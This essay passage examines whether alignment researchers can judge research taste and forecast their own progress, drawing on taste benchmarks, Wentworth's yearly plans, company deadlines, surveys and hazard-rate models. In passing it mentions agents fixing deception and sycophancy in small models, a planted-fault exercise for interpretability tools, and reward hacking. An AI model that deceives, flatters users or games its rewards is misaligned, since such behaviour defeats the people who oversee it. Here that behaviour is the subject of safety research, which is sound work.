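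Nanda makes the same distinction in his 2025 account of learning to do research. He thinks talent plays an important role but that people largely learn taste, and he sorts research skills by how quickly they get feedback. Feedback takes minutes or hours for writing and debugging experiments, weeks for prioritising and knowing when to change direction, and months for coming up with good research ideas. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he hopes his advice will help in "any empirical science with short feedback loops", and possibly beyond. *A Model of Research Skill*, which draws on interviews with Nanda and other researchers, suggests that feedback is worse in research than in programming or startups.

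In alignment, the feedback looks roughly like this:

| Judgment | When the researcher finds out | How clear the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| How an experiment will come out | Days or weeks | Usually clear |
| Whether an idea is sound | Hours if a colleague spots a flaw, otherwise perhaps years | Clear if there is an obvious flaw |
| Whether a question matters | Years, if ever | Rarely clear |
| How near a result is | When the result arrives, if it does | Clear, but only one answer per project |

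Alignment may also fail the regularity condition. Researchers who have spent years with today's models have learned how those models behave, but more capable models may behave differently.

Mentors can give feedback much faster than results can. A student who ranks ten project ideas can compare her ranking with her mentor's the same afternoon. But this teaches her to agree with her mentor, which helps only as far as the mentor's taste has been tested, and no mentor has yet seen an alignment agenda succeed or fail on superintelligent systems.

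Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning and puzzle solving, expects people who do real research in a field to become decent at predicting which directions in it will work. He doubts that this ability carries over well to unfamiliar fields. He once used a calibration game to practise matching his confidence to his accuracy. He got good at it within a couple of hours, but the skill transferred poorly to predictions about things he cared about. He writes that "we are guessing" about what counts as good taste in existential safety research.

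### Predicting experiments and choosing them

Human experts did no better than chance when asked to predict the results of experiments on language processing, even though experiments are where experts get the most feedback and so should predict best. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On the language processing ideas, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, and an AI system trained for the task was right 64.4% of the time.

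This is a hard version of the task. Both ideas had made it into a paper, so many of the comparisons were probably close, and the experts were judging other people's methods from descriptions. A researcher predicting the outcome of her own next experiment knows much more about the set-up. Still, this finding is a reason not to assume that experience in a field is enough to predict results well.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well people and AI models choose the next experiment after seeing the results of the last one. Its eight tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The same AI coder carried out everyone's experiments, so programming skill made no difference. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task, with up to 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor. The best human attempt became the standard for the AI models to beat.

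The main measure is how much computing time a model saves. If the expert needs 20 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The typical expert was probably further behind, because the comparison used the best human attempt on each task.

How fast the leading models appear to be improving depends heavily on the measure. Their multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months. One likely reason is that scores improve slowly late in a task, so a small advantage in score can save many hours.

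Jaffe and Sherburn gave both the experts and the models a question and a score to improve, and deliberately chose tasks that are easy to check and give quick feedback. The experiment therefore measures tactical taste under favourable conditions. Someone could do well on it and still not know which questions matter for alignment.

Experts can also change their minds about an idea once somebody has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out one idea, written by either a human expert or an AI model. Reviewers had scored the AI model's ideas higher on paper, but after the work was done, scores for those ideas fell further than scores for the human ones, which closed the gap. If the first scores had just been noisy, both sets should have fallen by about the same amount, so the reviewers had apparently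 been too generous to the AI model's ideas.

### How far safety researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how researchers judge AI safety proposals. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four of the researchers scored the three proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores.

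Researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, so talking did not bring people closer to those outside their own pair. Agreement was higher for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, which matched other researchers' preferences 68% of the time, but fewer than one in five comparisons involved such judgments.

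The low agreement may have causes other than poor taste. The same model wrote all three proposals in a set, so they may have been of similar quality. A commenter on *TASTE* also calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 28% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, both researchers found it confusing, or it was unclear how fully a proposal had to answer its question. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Misreadings can be fixed by rereading the proposal, but disagreements about how future systems will behave can only be settled by experience with those systems.

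To test AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. Because these are clear cases, the 53% is a better guide to how often two researchers agree about an ordinary pair.

Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models Baig and colleagues tested, matched the experts' choice in 60% of the 92 pairs. Someone guessing on 92 independent pairs would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so Fable 5 was at the edge of the range expected from guessing. The other 18 models all scored within it. If all 19 had been guessing independently, there would have been roughly a 40% to 50% chance that at least one did as well as Fable 5. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed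 to reason for longer, which is some evidence that it was not just guessing.

Part of the gap between models and people may come from how the test works. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done much worse on the other 18. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question most directly, despite instructions not to. The models also couldn't discuss their choices, and one of the benchmark's creators agreed with a commenter that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked.

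All these scores measure agreement with experts, who can agree and still be wrong. If the researchers all overrated the same technique, a model would score lower for noticing its flaw. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that human researchers do share systematic biases, and that hard-to-check work will therefore contain undetected errors.

TastyBench tries to avoid relying on opinions by using the speed at which a paper gathers citations to measure how much it helped its field. AI models predicted citation speed badly, but the benchmark's creators suspect the measure itself is flawed. Citations also partly reflect other researchers' taste, so a paper that is wrong but fashionable can be cited often.

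### When many attempts can replace good judgment

For some alignment failures, researchers can measure directly whether a remedy works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such failures to fix in small models. The failures included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours.

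For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest was unequal, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as equal. The people submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

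The scoring also disadvantaged first attempts. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks but none of it on a third would score zero. An agent could see the zero and adjust the method. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

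A second comparison is more informative about taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups had similar scores, so the researchers' judgment about where to begin made no clear difference, probably because a bad start matters little when another attempt takes half an hour.

Trial and error would take much longer with slower experiments. If each attempt took a week, five agents would need 30 weeks to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues expect this problem with failures that appear only when a model works on something for days, and they suggest training AI systems to forecast which remedies will work before anyone runs the experiment. Good research taste is therefore most valuable when feedback is slow, but that is also when people have the fewest chances to develop it.

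People also still had to decide which failures to work on and how to measure them. The agents could not improve on a failure that nobody had noticed. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and much of the disagreement over how close researchers are to solving alignment is about that kind of research.

### Work that feels productive

Quick feedback can make the wrong work feel like progress. Arnold describes his first attempt at a problem from *Thinking Physics*, a book of physics puzzles. He came up with several approaches, tried each one, considered what he might have missed and made estimates. This felt very productive, but his answer was wrong. His study partner, who relied more on thought experiments, got it right.

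Similarly, in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, he would start with the parts of a level that were easy to move around, and they often turned out to have nothing to do with the solution. In other games he would make choices that gained him 10 extra units of production, then reach a stage where he needed 100, which would have required a different way of thinking from the start.

John Wentworth makes a related argument about the whole field in a 2024 essay he calls a postmortem on AI alignment. He compares most safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight, although he lost them somewhere darker. In his story of two researchers, the one with tangible outputs feels that the work is making progress. Funders and employers can see those outputs too, so they may reward that kind of work.

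Wentworth claims that people feel progress when they produce things, whether or not those things help, and that most current work avoids the problems that matter most. The first claim is plausible and fits Arnold's experience, but it doesn't establish the second. If researchers would feel productive whether or not their work was useful, the feeling isn't evidence either way.

The usual reply is that tractable work builds tools and knowledge needed for the harder problems. Chen and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. Their agents could make progress on deception only because other researchers had already built ways to measure it.

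But this reply can excuse almost any project, since nearly all research produces some tool or some knowledge. The reply is more convincing when a researcher can name the harder problem her tool is for and explain what the tool would let people do. She can then show it to people working on that problem and see whether they use it. She would have an answer within months, from people who don't share her feeling of progress, though their using the tool wouldn't prove that the problem matters or that anyone is close to solving it.

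## How alignment researchers have judged their own progress

John Wentworth has published a report on his alignment work at the end of every year from 2021 to 2025. Together, the reports are probably the longest public record of an alignment researcher judging his own progress. No experiment has tracked for years, rather than minutes, how close someone feels to solving a problem, and these reports are the nearest thing to one.

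### One researcher's forecasts

In *The Plan*, from December 2021, Wentworth gave his approach a better than even chance of working before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything a human mind can. His median estimate for AGI was 10 to 15 years. The forecast was about whether the plan would work before AGI arrived, not whether it would work within 10 to 15 years. The odds could therefore fall if the plan seemed likely to take longer or AGI seemed likely to arrive sooner.

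Wentworth thought the field didn't yet know which questions to ask. He expected it to have a general roadmap and a set of tools in about five years. He based this estimate on "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a gut feeling about how close the concepts were. He also hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting natural abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022.

A year later he revealed a more optimistic private estimate, which left out the allowance for overruns he had included in his better than even odds. He had extrapolated from his gut feeling about the rate of progress and arrived at eight years, with about three for the core concepts and five for making them work in practice. In December 2022 he thought he was on schedule, with seven years to go.

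He also thought a shared approach was forming somewhat faster than expected. He, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had all arrived at roughly the same problem, and interpretability researchers seemed to be heading towards it too. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would mainly be working on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

But the algorithms hadn't arrived. Theory had progressed faster than he expected and practice slower. He called this a potential red flag, because theory can progress quickly when it is disconnected from reality, but the difference was still too small to worry him much.

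*The Plan − 2023 Version* gives no overall odds. In December 2024, Wentworth wrote that he had largely given up hope of the field soon agreeing on its questions and methods, and he put the chance of a good outcome at "definitely below 50%". Earlier that year, he and his colleague David Lorell had estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. He thought they might manage it, because working with Lorell had already roughly tripled his own productivity. *The Plan − 2025 Update* gives no new odds.

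| Forecast | When he made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms by mid-2022 | December 2021 | They didn't arrive |
| Core concepts in about three years | Privately, published in December 2022 | At the end of 2025 he was looking for the next foothold |
| A roadmap and tools for the field in about five years | December 2021 | He had largely given up on this by December 2024 |
| The field mainly decodes networks' internal language within one to two years (40%) | December 2022 | Apparently not, judging by his 2024 update |
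| The plan works before AGI (better than 50%) | December 2021 | Undecided |

The first four all went worse than he had hoped. The 40% forecast counts least against him, because it meant he thought the event probably wouldn't happen. The misses also aren't independent, since a delay in the theory would delay everything that relies on it.

The 2024 odds aren't directly comparable with those from 2021, because they are for a good outcome, which could happen without his plan. But if the plan would bring a good outcome by working in time, its success can't be more likely than a good outcome, so his odds for the plan must also have dropped below even.

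The productivity estimate suggests a larger change. In 2024 Wentworth thought AGI was about ten years away, or two to three if the newest models could soon improve themselves. If being on track meant finishing in ten years, the remaining work would take 30 to 40 years at the pace of 2024. He didn't give this figure, and some of the increase from his 2022 estimate of seven years probably reflects help he no longer expected from the rest of the field. Even so, a solution seems to have been much further away after two years of work than he had estimated in 2022.

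### What changed his mind

Wentworth became more pessimistic in 2024 because other researchers had not converged on a shared approach, which he could observe without any sense of how near a solution was. His gut feeling doesn't seem to have caused the change, since he still thought that he and Lorell had achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020 from two people. He had also used convergence as evidence for his optimism in 2022, when three theorists were working on similar problems, but they turned out to be a poor guide to what the whole field would do.

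His standard for success also rose. Researchers whose standards rise with experience can make real progress without feeling closer to a solution. In 2022 he said an experiment with a small image network had worked quite well. In a comment two years later, he said the experiment had achieved about as much as a 2024 image-editing project that he considered a major mistake.

The forecasts also had little influence on what he did. In 2021, and again in 2023, he wrote that he would not change strategy much unless AGI was only 18 to 24 months away, because he expected even partial progress on the fundamentals to be worth more than anything else he could do. If he is right, he can choose his work sensibly without knowing how close he is to finishing.

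One reader of the 2025 update cited the productivity estimate and complained that Wentworth didn't seem to be making much progress, given how close he had said he was. The reader thought Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a very general theory, when he should have studied many particular cases and generalised slowly.

Another reader guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell had, and that most of the work remained. The reader could imagine the number being 1,000 but thought 100 very unlikely. Someone who replied disagreed strongly and ranked Wentworth third among all thinkers on the philosophy of alignment, but still doubted that his mathematics put him almost on track. These readers were judging the same results and disagreed mostly about how much there is to understand, which is hard to know in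 advance.

### Deadlines set by companies

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company promised it a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The team first aimed to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one. OpenAI called the four-year goal extremely ambitious and didn't say how likely the team was to reach it.

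A few months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined the team, had argued that alignment was solvable but "not on track". In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, published on For Our Posterity, he counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, out of about 400 at the company. On this view, the field was behind because too few people were working on the problem, not because it was too hard.

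The Superalignment team lasted ten months. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that he was concerned the company wasn't on track to solve AI safety problems. The team's end is therefore evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but only weak evidence of how far away a solution was.

The four years don't end until July 2027, and other researchers have since reached part of the first milestone. The AI agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested in 2026 beat experienced people at fixing alignment failures when a score measured the results. AI models have done much worse at judging research proposals.

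In an April 2025 essay on interpretability, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers could examine a model with something like a brain scan and find a wide range of faults. He also said that Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, about three years before the early end of his forecast. The two abilities may not be exactly the same, and a company can reasonably aim for a date it expects to miss. Unless a target comes with stated odds of meeting it, missing it doesn't show that anyone judged their progress badly.

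Amodei's evidence included an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams, some using interpretability tools, tried to find it. Exercises like this could also help researchers judge whether the target has been met. Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so researchers can't tell whether a tool has found most of them. They can count how many planted faults it finds, but these may be easier to spot than faults that arise on their own.

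### Asking the whole field

Fourteen people met in London in the summer of 2022 to discuss AI safety. On a whiteboard, they drew their forecasts for AGI and then for when alignment would be solved. Very few had ever thought through the second question, and the forecasts from those few extended no further than 2037.

Apart Research, which reported this, used the date to estimate the chance that a solution would arrive before AGI. It assumed a bell curve for the solution's arrival, centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years, compared this with a public forecast for AGI, and got 58.73%. The two decimal places are misleading, because the calculation starts from a few guesses on a whiteboard. The bell curve also puts about 7% of the probability before 2022, when alignment was clearly unsolved.

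More seriously, a commenter noticed that the calculation treats the two dates as independent, though they probably affect each other. More capable AI could speed up alignment research, for example, and progress on alignment could make companies more willing to build AGI. The chance could be higher or lower depending on how strong these effects are.

In early 2024, the company AE Studio ran a larger survey, with gloomier results. Few of the more than one hundred alignment researchers it questioned thought that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI. Like Wentworth's odds, their answers combine a belief about alignment with a belief about AGI. Two researchers could agree about how much work is left and still answer differently because one expects AGI in five years and the other in thirty.

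Averages can also hide how much people disagree. Apart Research collected published estimates of the risk of disaster from AGI, some of them several years old. The estimates averaged about 29% but ranged from 0.00002% to 90%.

### "About 10% done"

Roger Dearnaley, who has followed the field since 2009, guessed in early 2026 that alignment was about 10% to 20% done. He used AI models to estimate the effort behind the examples on Chris Olah's scale of difficulty.

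By these estimates, making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work. Rocketry took about 3.5 million up to the end of the Apollo programme. Alignment had received between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a midpoint of about 10,000.

Dearnaley then looked at what the other two fields had achieved after 10,000 person-years. Steam safety reached that total at some point in the 1880s, when engineers had nearly solved the problem. Rocketry reached it in about 1950, when the Americans had test-fired most of their captured German V-2s and were starting on an improved version. Alignment seemed to him less finished than steam safety had been at that stage but further along than rocketry, so he concluded that it would probably take more work than steam safety and less than rocketry.

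This comparison gives a very wide range for the total work needed. The percentage comes from Dearnaley's judgment of the field's achievements, mostly from the past five years. If the field has done 20% of the work in 3,600 person-years, the total is 18,000 person-years. If it has done 10% in 27,000, the total is 270,000, or 15 times as much. A reader who broadly agreed with him pointed out that even a better model would leave huge uncertainty, but thought almost any version would show that alignment needs to go faster. Dearnaley also thinks the field probably won't finish in time, on his working assumption that 5 to 20 years remain.

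The percentage is also based on the assumption that the remaining work resembles the finished work. Dearnaley doubts that solving alignment depends on one big idea, but he can't rule it out. He made a similar estimate for P versus NP, where nobody can list the remaining steps, and he admits that estimate was very arbitrary.

Dearnaley's estimate of the chance of disaster has fallen by at least half, partly because AI turned out differently from what he had feared. Researchers once worried that human values were too complex to write down as a score for an AI system to maximise. He guesses that a passable description would take about a gigabyte, far too much to write by hand. But language models pick up this kind of information from human text, which brought alignment closer to a solution by removing part of the problem.

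Dearnaley also noticed that his estimates kept moving in the same direction. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because their current estimate should already include any change they expect. He thinks he may have been too pessimistic before or too slow to react to good news, though the pattern could also be chance.

### Whether current methods are enough

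David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, changed his mind even more. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, partly because current models were more aligned than he had expected. The new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so he can't have based it on a feeling that a solution was near.

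Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job, is similarly encouraged by language models, which he thinks understand human values fairly well from training on human text. He expects developers to survive their mistakes because he thinks no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly.

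His critics accept much of the good news. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says basic methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected, but he expects many things to break once models are far beyond human ability. Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer. On his view, even if researchers had a method that worked, companies might not use it.

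Other researchers disagree more sharply. At a debate in August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Resolution, raised his hand to signal strong disagreement.

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better. If four approaches each had a 30% chance and any one of them would be enough, the chance that at least one worked would be 76% if their outcomes were independent, but only 30% if they all succeeded or failed together. Christiano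 hopes AI systems will work out the solution themselves, so the date of a solution depends partly on how good those systems become at alignment research.

### Does feeling far away mean anything?

In 2022 Kat Woods, the founder of the charity Nonlinear, argued that AI safety researchers had become too sure of failure. She accepted that it was defensible to put the chance of disaster as high as 95% if nothing changed, but she objected to how confidently some researchers held such views.

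Woods borrowed an example from Yudkowsky, who had used it to argue that AGI might be closer than it seemed. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build the first powered aeroplane. Until researchers know how to solve a problem, she wrote, it often feels the same whether the solution is a year or decades away, so alignment may feel decades away even if it will be solved next year.

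The puzzle experiments give this some support, since people felt almost as cold shortly before an insight as they did on riddles they never solved. But if the feeling is uninformative, it can't support optimism either. Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance to a solution within a year, before considering how far away it feels. If people within a year of a solution are just as likely to feel far away as everyone else, the researcher should stay at 5%. If 80% of them feel that way, compared with 95% of everyone else, the chance falls only to 4.2%. The original 5% has to come from other evidence, such as how long similar problems have taken.

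Many pessimists don't rely on this feeling. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence built with roughly today's understanding and methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals, so they expect human extinction if anyone builds one. Their argument may be wrong, but Woods's point about feelings doesn't show that it is.

The story of the Wright brothers is also weaker support than it looks. In a 1908 speech, Wilbur said he had told Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, and that he had avoided predictions ever since. He made the forecast after their glider produced much less lift than they had expected from published tables. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of many small model wings. By the end of 1902 they had a glider they could control, and mainly still needed to build an engine and propellers.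 Wilbur would probably have given a shorter estimate by then.

People repeat the story because Wilbur turned out to be so wrong. They rarely quote the inventors who thought in 1850 that flight was fifty years away and were about right. Optimists who failed also get less attention. Samuel Langley had government money and a full-sized aircraft ready to launch in 1903, but it crashed into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew. To find out how well inventors could sense their distance from success, someone would need the forecasts of everyone working on flight, including those who never flew.

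Woods also made an argument that didn't depend on feelings: only about 150 people were working full-time on technical AI safety, so progress would be slow even if the problem weren't especially hard. A commenter replied that adding people rarely leads to more exploration, and that the field had produced almost no new agendas in five years despite its growth. If the commenter was right, a shortage of people doesn't explain the slow progress. Woods's argument has also weakened since 2022 because the field has grown, so its size explains less of the slow progress.

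### Insights and listed steps

People should be able to forecast the next steps of a known method better than they can forecast when an insight will come. Wentworth's record contains too few forecasts to test this. His dates for the core concepts and the field's roadmap both depended on new ideas, and neither has worked out as he hoped. The algorithms looked more like the next step of a known method, but they were late too. By the end of 2022 he again lacked enough theory, so the algorithms may have needed more new ideas than he had realised.

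The company targets are not yet much evidence of whether researchers can judge their own progress. Anthropic's interpretability deadline and OpenAI's original four-year deadline both fall in 2027, and OpenAI disbanded the team that was meant to meet its deadline.

A proper comparison would take far more forecasts. Suppose researchers meet 80% of their deadlines for listed steps but only 50% of their deadlines for work that needs an insight. A study would need about 40 independent forecasts of each kind to have a good chance of detecting even this large a difference. Research teams' old project plans and grant applications probably contain enough. The study would have to include failed projects as well as successful ones, and the researchers running it would have to decide, before learning the outcomes, which forecasts depended on an insight.

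## Estimating time to a solution from base rates and effort spent

A forecaster who can't sense how close a solution is can still make an estimate from how often people solve comparable problems and how long they have already worked on this one. In the 1987 experiments, other people's results were a much better guide to which riddles a student would solve than the student's own predictions. Turning such a record into a forecast takes some simple mathematics and a few assumptions, and the assumptions usually affect the answer more.

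### Learning from failure

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that someone solves a problem next, given that nobody has solved it yet. If T is the time of the solution, the hazard rate at time t is

h(t) = P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt

for a very short interval Δt.

If the rate is known and constant at λ, the chance that the problem stays unsolved for another s years is e^(−λs), however long people have already tried. At 2% a year, the chance of a solution in the next ten years is 18%, whether the problem is new or a century old. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that only a constant rate makes this chance independent of the time already spent.

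In a poll reported by Gasarch in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow joked that the date when someone would settle P versus NP followed a Poisson distribution, "so I'll always say 50 years in the future." He could keep giving that answer because a forecaster who already knows the rate learns nothing from another year of failure.

Usually nobody knows how likely a research agenda is to succeed in a given year. Suppose half of all agendas are easy, with a 50% chance of succeeding each year, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. A new agenda then has a 25.5% chance of succeeding in its first year. If it hasn't succeeded after five years, it is almost certainly hard, since only 3% of easy agendas last that long. Its estimated chance for the next year is then 2.6%, even though the agenda hasn't become any harder.

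### When the rate is unknown

A more flexible method allows any positive rate instead of just two. The forecaster starts with a prior, which describes how likely they think each rate is before seeing the evidence. The gamma distribution is a convenient choice. It gives each rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), and its average rate is a/b.

If the true rate is λ, the chance of t years without a solution is e^(−λt). Multiplying the prior by this chance gives λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+t)λ), which is another gamma distribution with b + t in place of b. Averaging e^(−λs) over this new distribution gives the chance that the problem stays unsolved for another s years, which is ((b + t)/(b + t + s))^a. So

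P(solution in the next s years) = 1 − ((b + t)/(b + t + s))^a

With a = 1 and b = 5, the forecasts are:

| Years without a solution | Average rate | Chance in the next 5 years | Further wait for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% a year | 50% | 5 years |
| 5 | 10% a year | 33% | 10 years |
| 15 | 5% a year | 20% | 20 years |

The figure in the last column grows by one year for every year of failure. With this prior, a forecaster is right to keep moving the date back, even though it may look foolish. This is consistent with the rule that good forecasters can't predict which way their next revision will go on average. The estimated chance of a solution by a given date falls slightly in each year of failure, and these many small falls balance the one large rise if somebody succeeds.

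The more confident a forecaster is about the rate at the start, the less they learn from failure. With a = 10 and b = 50, the average rate is still 20% a year, but the forecaster is much more confident that the true rate is close to it. Their five-year chance starts at 61% and is still 52% after 15 years without a solution. Someone who founded an agenda may well hold a prior like this, while an outsider with the same average estimate but less confidence would put the five-year chance at 20% by then.

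Using the gamma prior also means assuming that the problem's own rate never changes. That is roughly right for a missing insight that is equally likely to come in any year, but not for incremental work. A team with eight known steps that take a year each has almost no chance of finishing in year two and a good chance in year eight, so a year without a solution can mean that the team is a year closer. The gamma prior also rules out impossible problems, because any positive rate leads to a solution eventually.

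### When the amount of work is unknown

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from effort instead of time. In his 2014 series on problems of unknown difficulty, each problem has a threshold D, and people solve it when the resources they have spent reach D. He meant one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, where people can't guess the order of magnitude of D. As a rough test, a forecaster should give no more than a 30% chance that D lies in any given tenfold range.

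Someone this uncertain might give equal weight to every doubling of D, from the smallest plausible amount x to the largest, y. This is a log-uniform prior, and with it the chance of success by the time people have spent z units is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x). If they have spent 10 units without success, the values below 10 drop out and 10 takes the place of x. When the problem needs at most 1,000 units, doubling the effort to 20 succeeds with probability

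ln(20/10)/ln(1,000/10) = ln 2/ln 100 ≈ 15%

The result doesn't depend much on the ceiling while the ceiling is far away. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold, to 100,000 units, only halves the chance, to 7.5%.

The ceiling matters far more later on. Doubling the effort from 100 to 200 units has a 30% chance of success, while doubling it from 500 to 1,000 is certain to succeed, but only because the forecaster assumed that 1,000 units are always enough. At 10 units, the forecaster could instead have given a 20% chance that the problem is impossible or needs more than 1,000 units. After 500 units without success, the chance of solving it within 1,000 would then be only 38%. Alignment researchers can't rule out that their problem is impossible, so their estimates need a similar allowance.

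Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under this distribution, every doubling of effort has the same chance of success, no matter how many doublings have failed. A reader of *how to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a copy of his post on another site, wasn't convinced that difficulty should follow this distribution. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* makes a related criticism of a model in which lines of inquiry differ in promise by many orders of magnitude. The model largely assumes the roughly logarithmic returns it produces.

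Forecasters who know something about a problem's structure should use that knowledge. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a task of unknown difficulty is followed by 1,000 units of predictable work, so the project takes at least 1,000 units in total. An alignment agenda might similarly need one new idea and then years of testing on real systems. A forecaster could apply the log-uniform prior to the search for the idea, then add the time needed for testing.

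### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics has better records than most fields, because people write down when they pose a conjecture and when someone settles it. At the end of 2010, New Scientist used 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. Readers objected that a list of solved problems leaves out those still unsolved.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of them settled and 84 open. A constant 1% chance of being settled each year fitted most of the data reasonably well, but so did several other distributions. They concluded that they had too little data, and that the mathematical profession had changed too much, to draw a meaningful conclusion.

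Hisano and Sornette still offered a best guess of 41% for the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024, which looks too high even on their own model. A constant rate of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for four decades, and the same rate gives only 11% for the years that remained. Hisano and Sornette say they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, so the match between their guess and the constant-rate figure may be a coincidence.

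*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a study by Bergal at the research group AI Impacts, also used Wikipedia and included open conjectures. A conjecture still open after 60 years counted as evidence about those 60 years only. The fitted curve has a half-life of 117 years, meaning half of the conjectures are still open after that time. The corresponding rate is about 0.6% a year, or a 6% chance of a solution in ten years. Hisano and Sornette's rate gives a ten-year chance of nearly 10%.

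Both studies have a similar weakness because people mostly remember particular kinds of conjecture. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the rate look too high. But very hard conjectures are also more famous, which would make it look too low, and quickly solved ones may never get a name.

A constant rate fits surprisingly well. If some conjectures are easier than others, the easy ones should be settled first and the rate should fall. One explanation is that the number of mathematicians was growing, which could keep the rate per year steady even as the rate per hour of work fell. Hisano and Sornette use world population, which grew by about 2% a year, as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. At that pace, total effort would have doubled about every 35 years. If 1% of open conjectures are settled each year, a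 conjecture has a 29% chance of being settled in 35 years. If attention to each conjecture grew along with the profession, that is a 29% chance for each doubling of effort, as with a Pareto distribution.

### Polls on P versus NP

William Gasarch has asked theorists three times when they expect someone to settle P versus NP. *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002) reports one of these polls, in which 79 of 100 people gave an answer. Seventeen wrongly expected a solution before 2020. One respondent recalled telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that the problem would be solved by 1990 "for sure".

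The share of respondents expecting a solution before 2100 was 62% in 2002, 53% in 2012 and 66% in 2019. The 2019 rise amazed Gasarch because he had seen little or no progress since 2012. Part of the change comes from how he asked. In 2002, 21 people said they didn't know, but nobody said so in 2019, when the poll used an online form. Even among people who gave a view, the share changed a lot, from 78% to 56% to about two-thirds, though there was little new evidence over that period.

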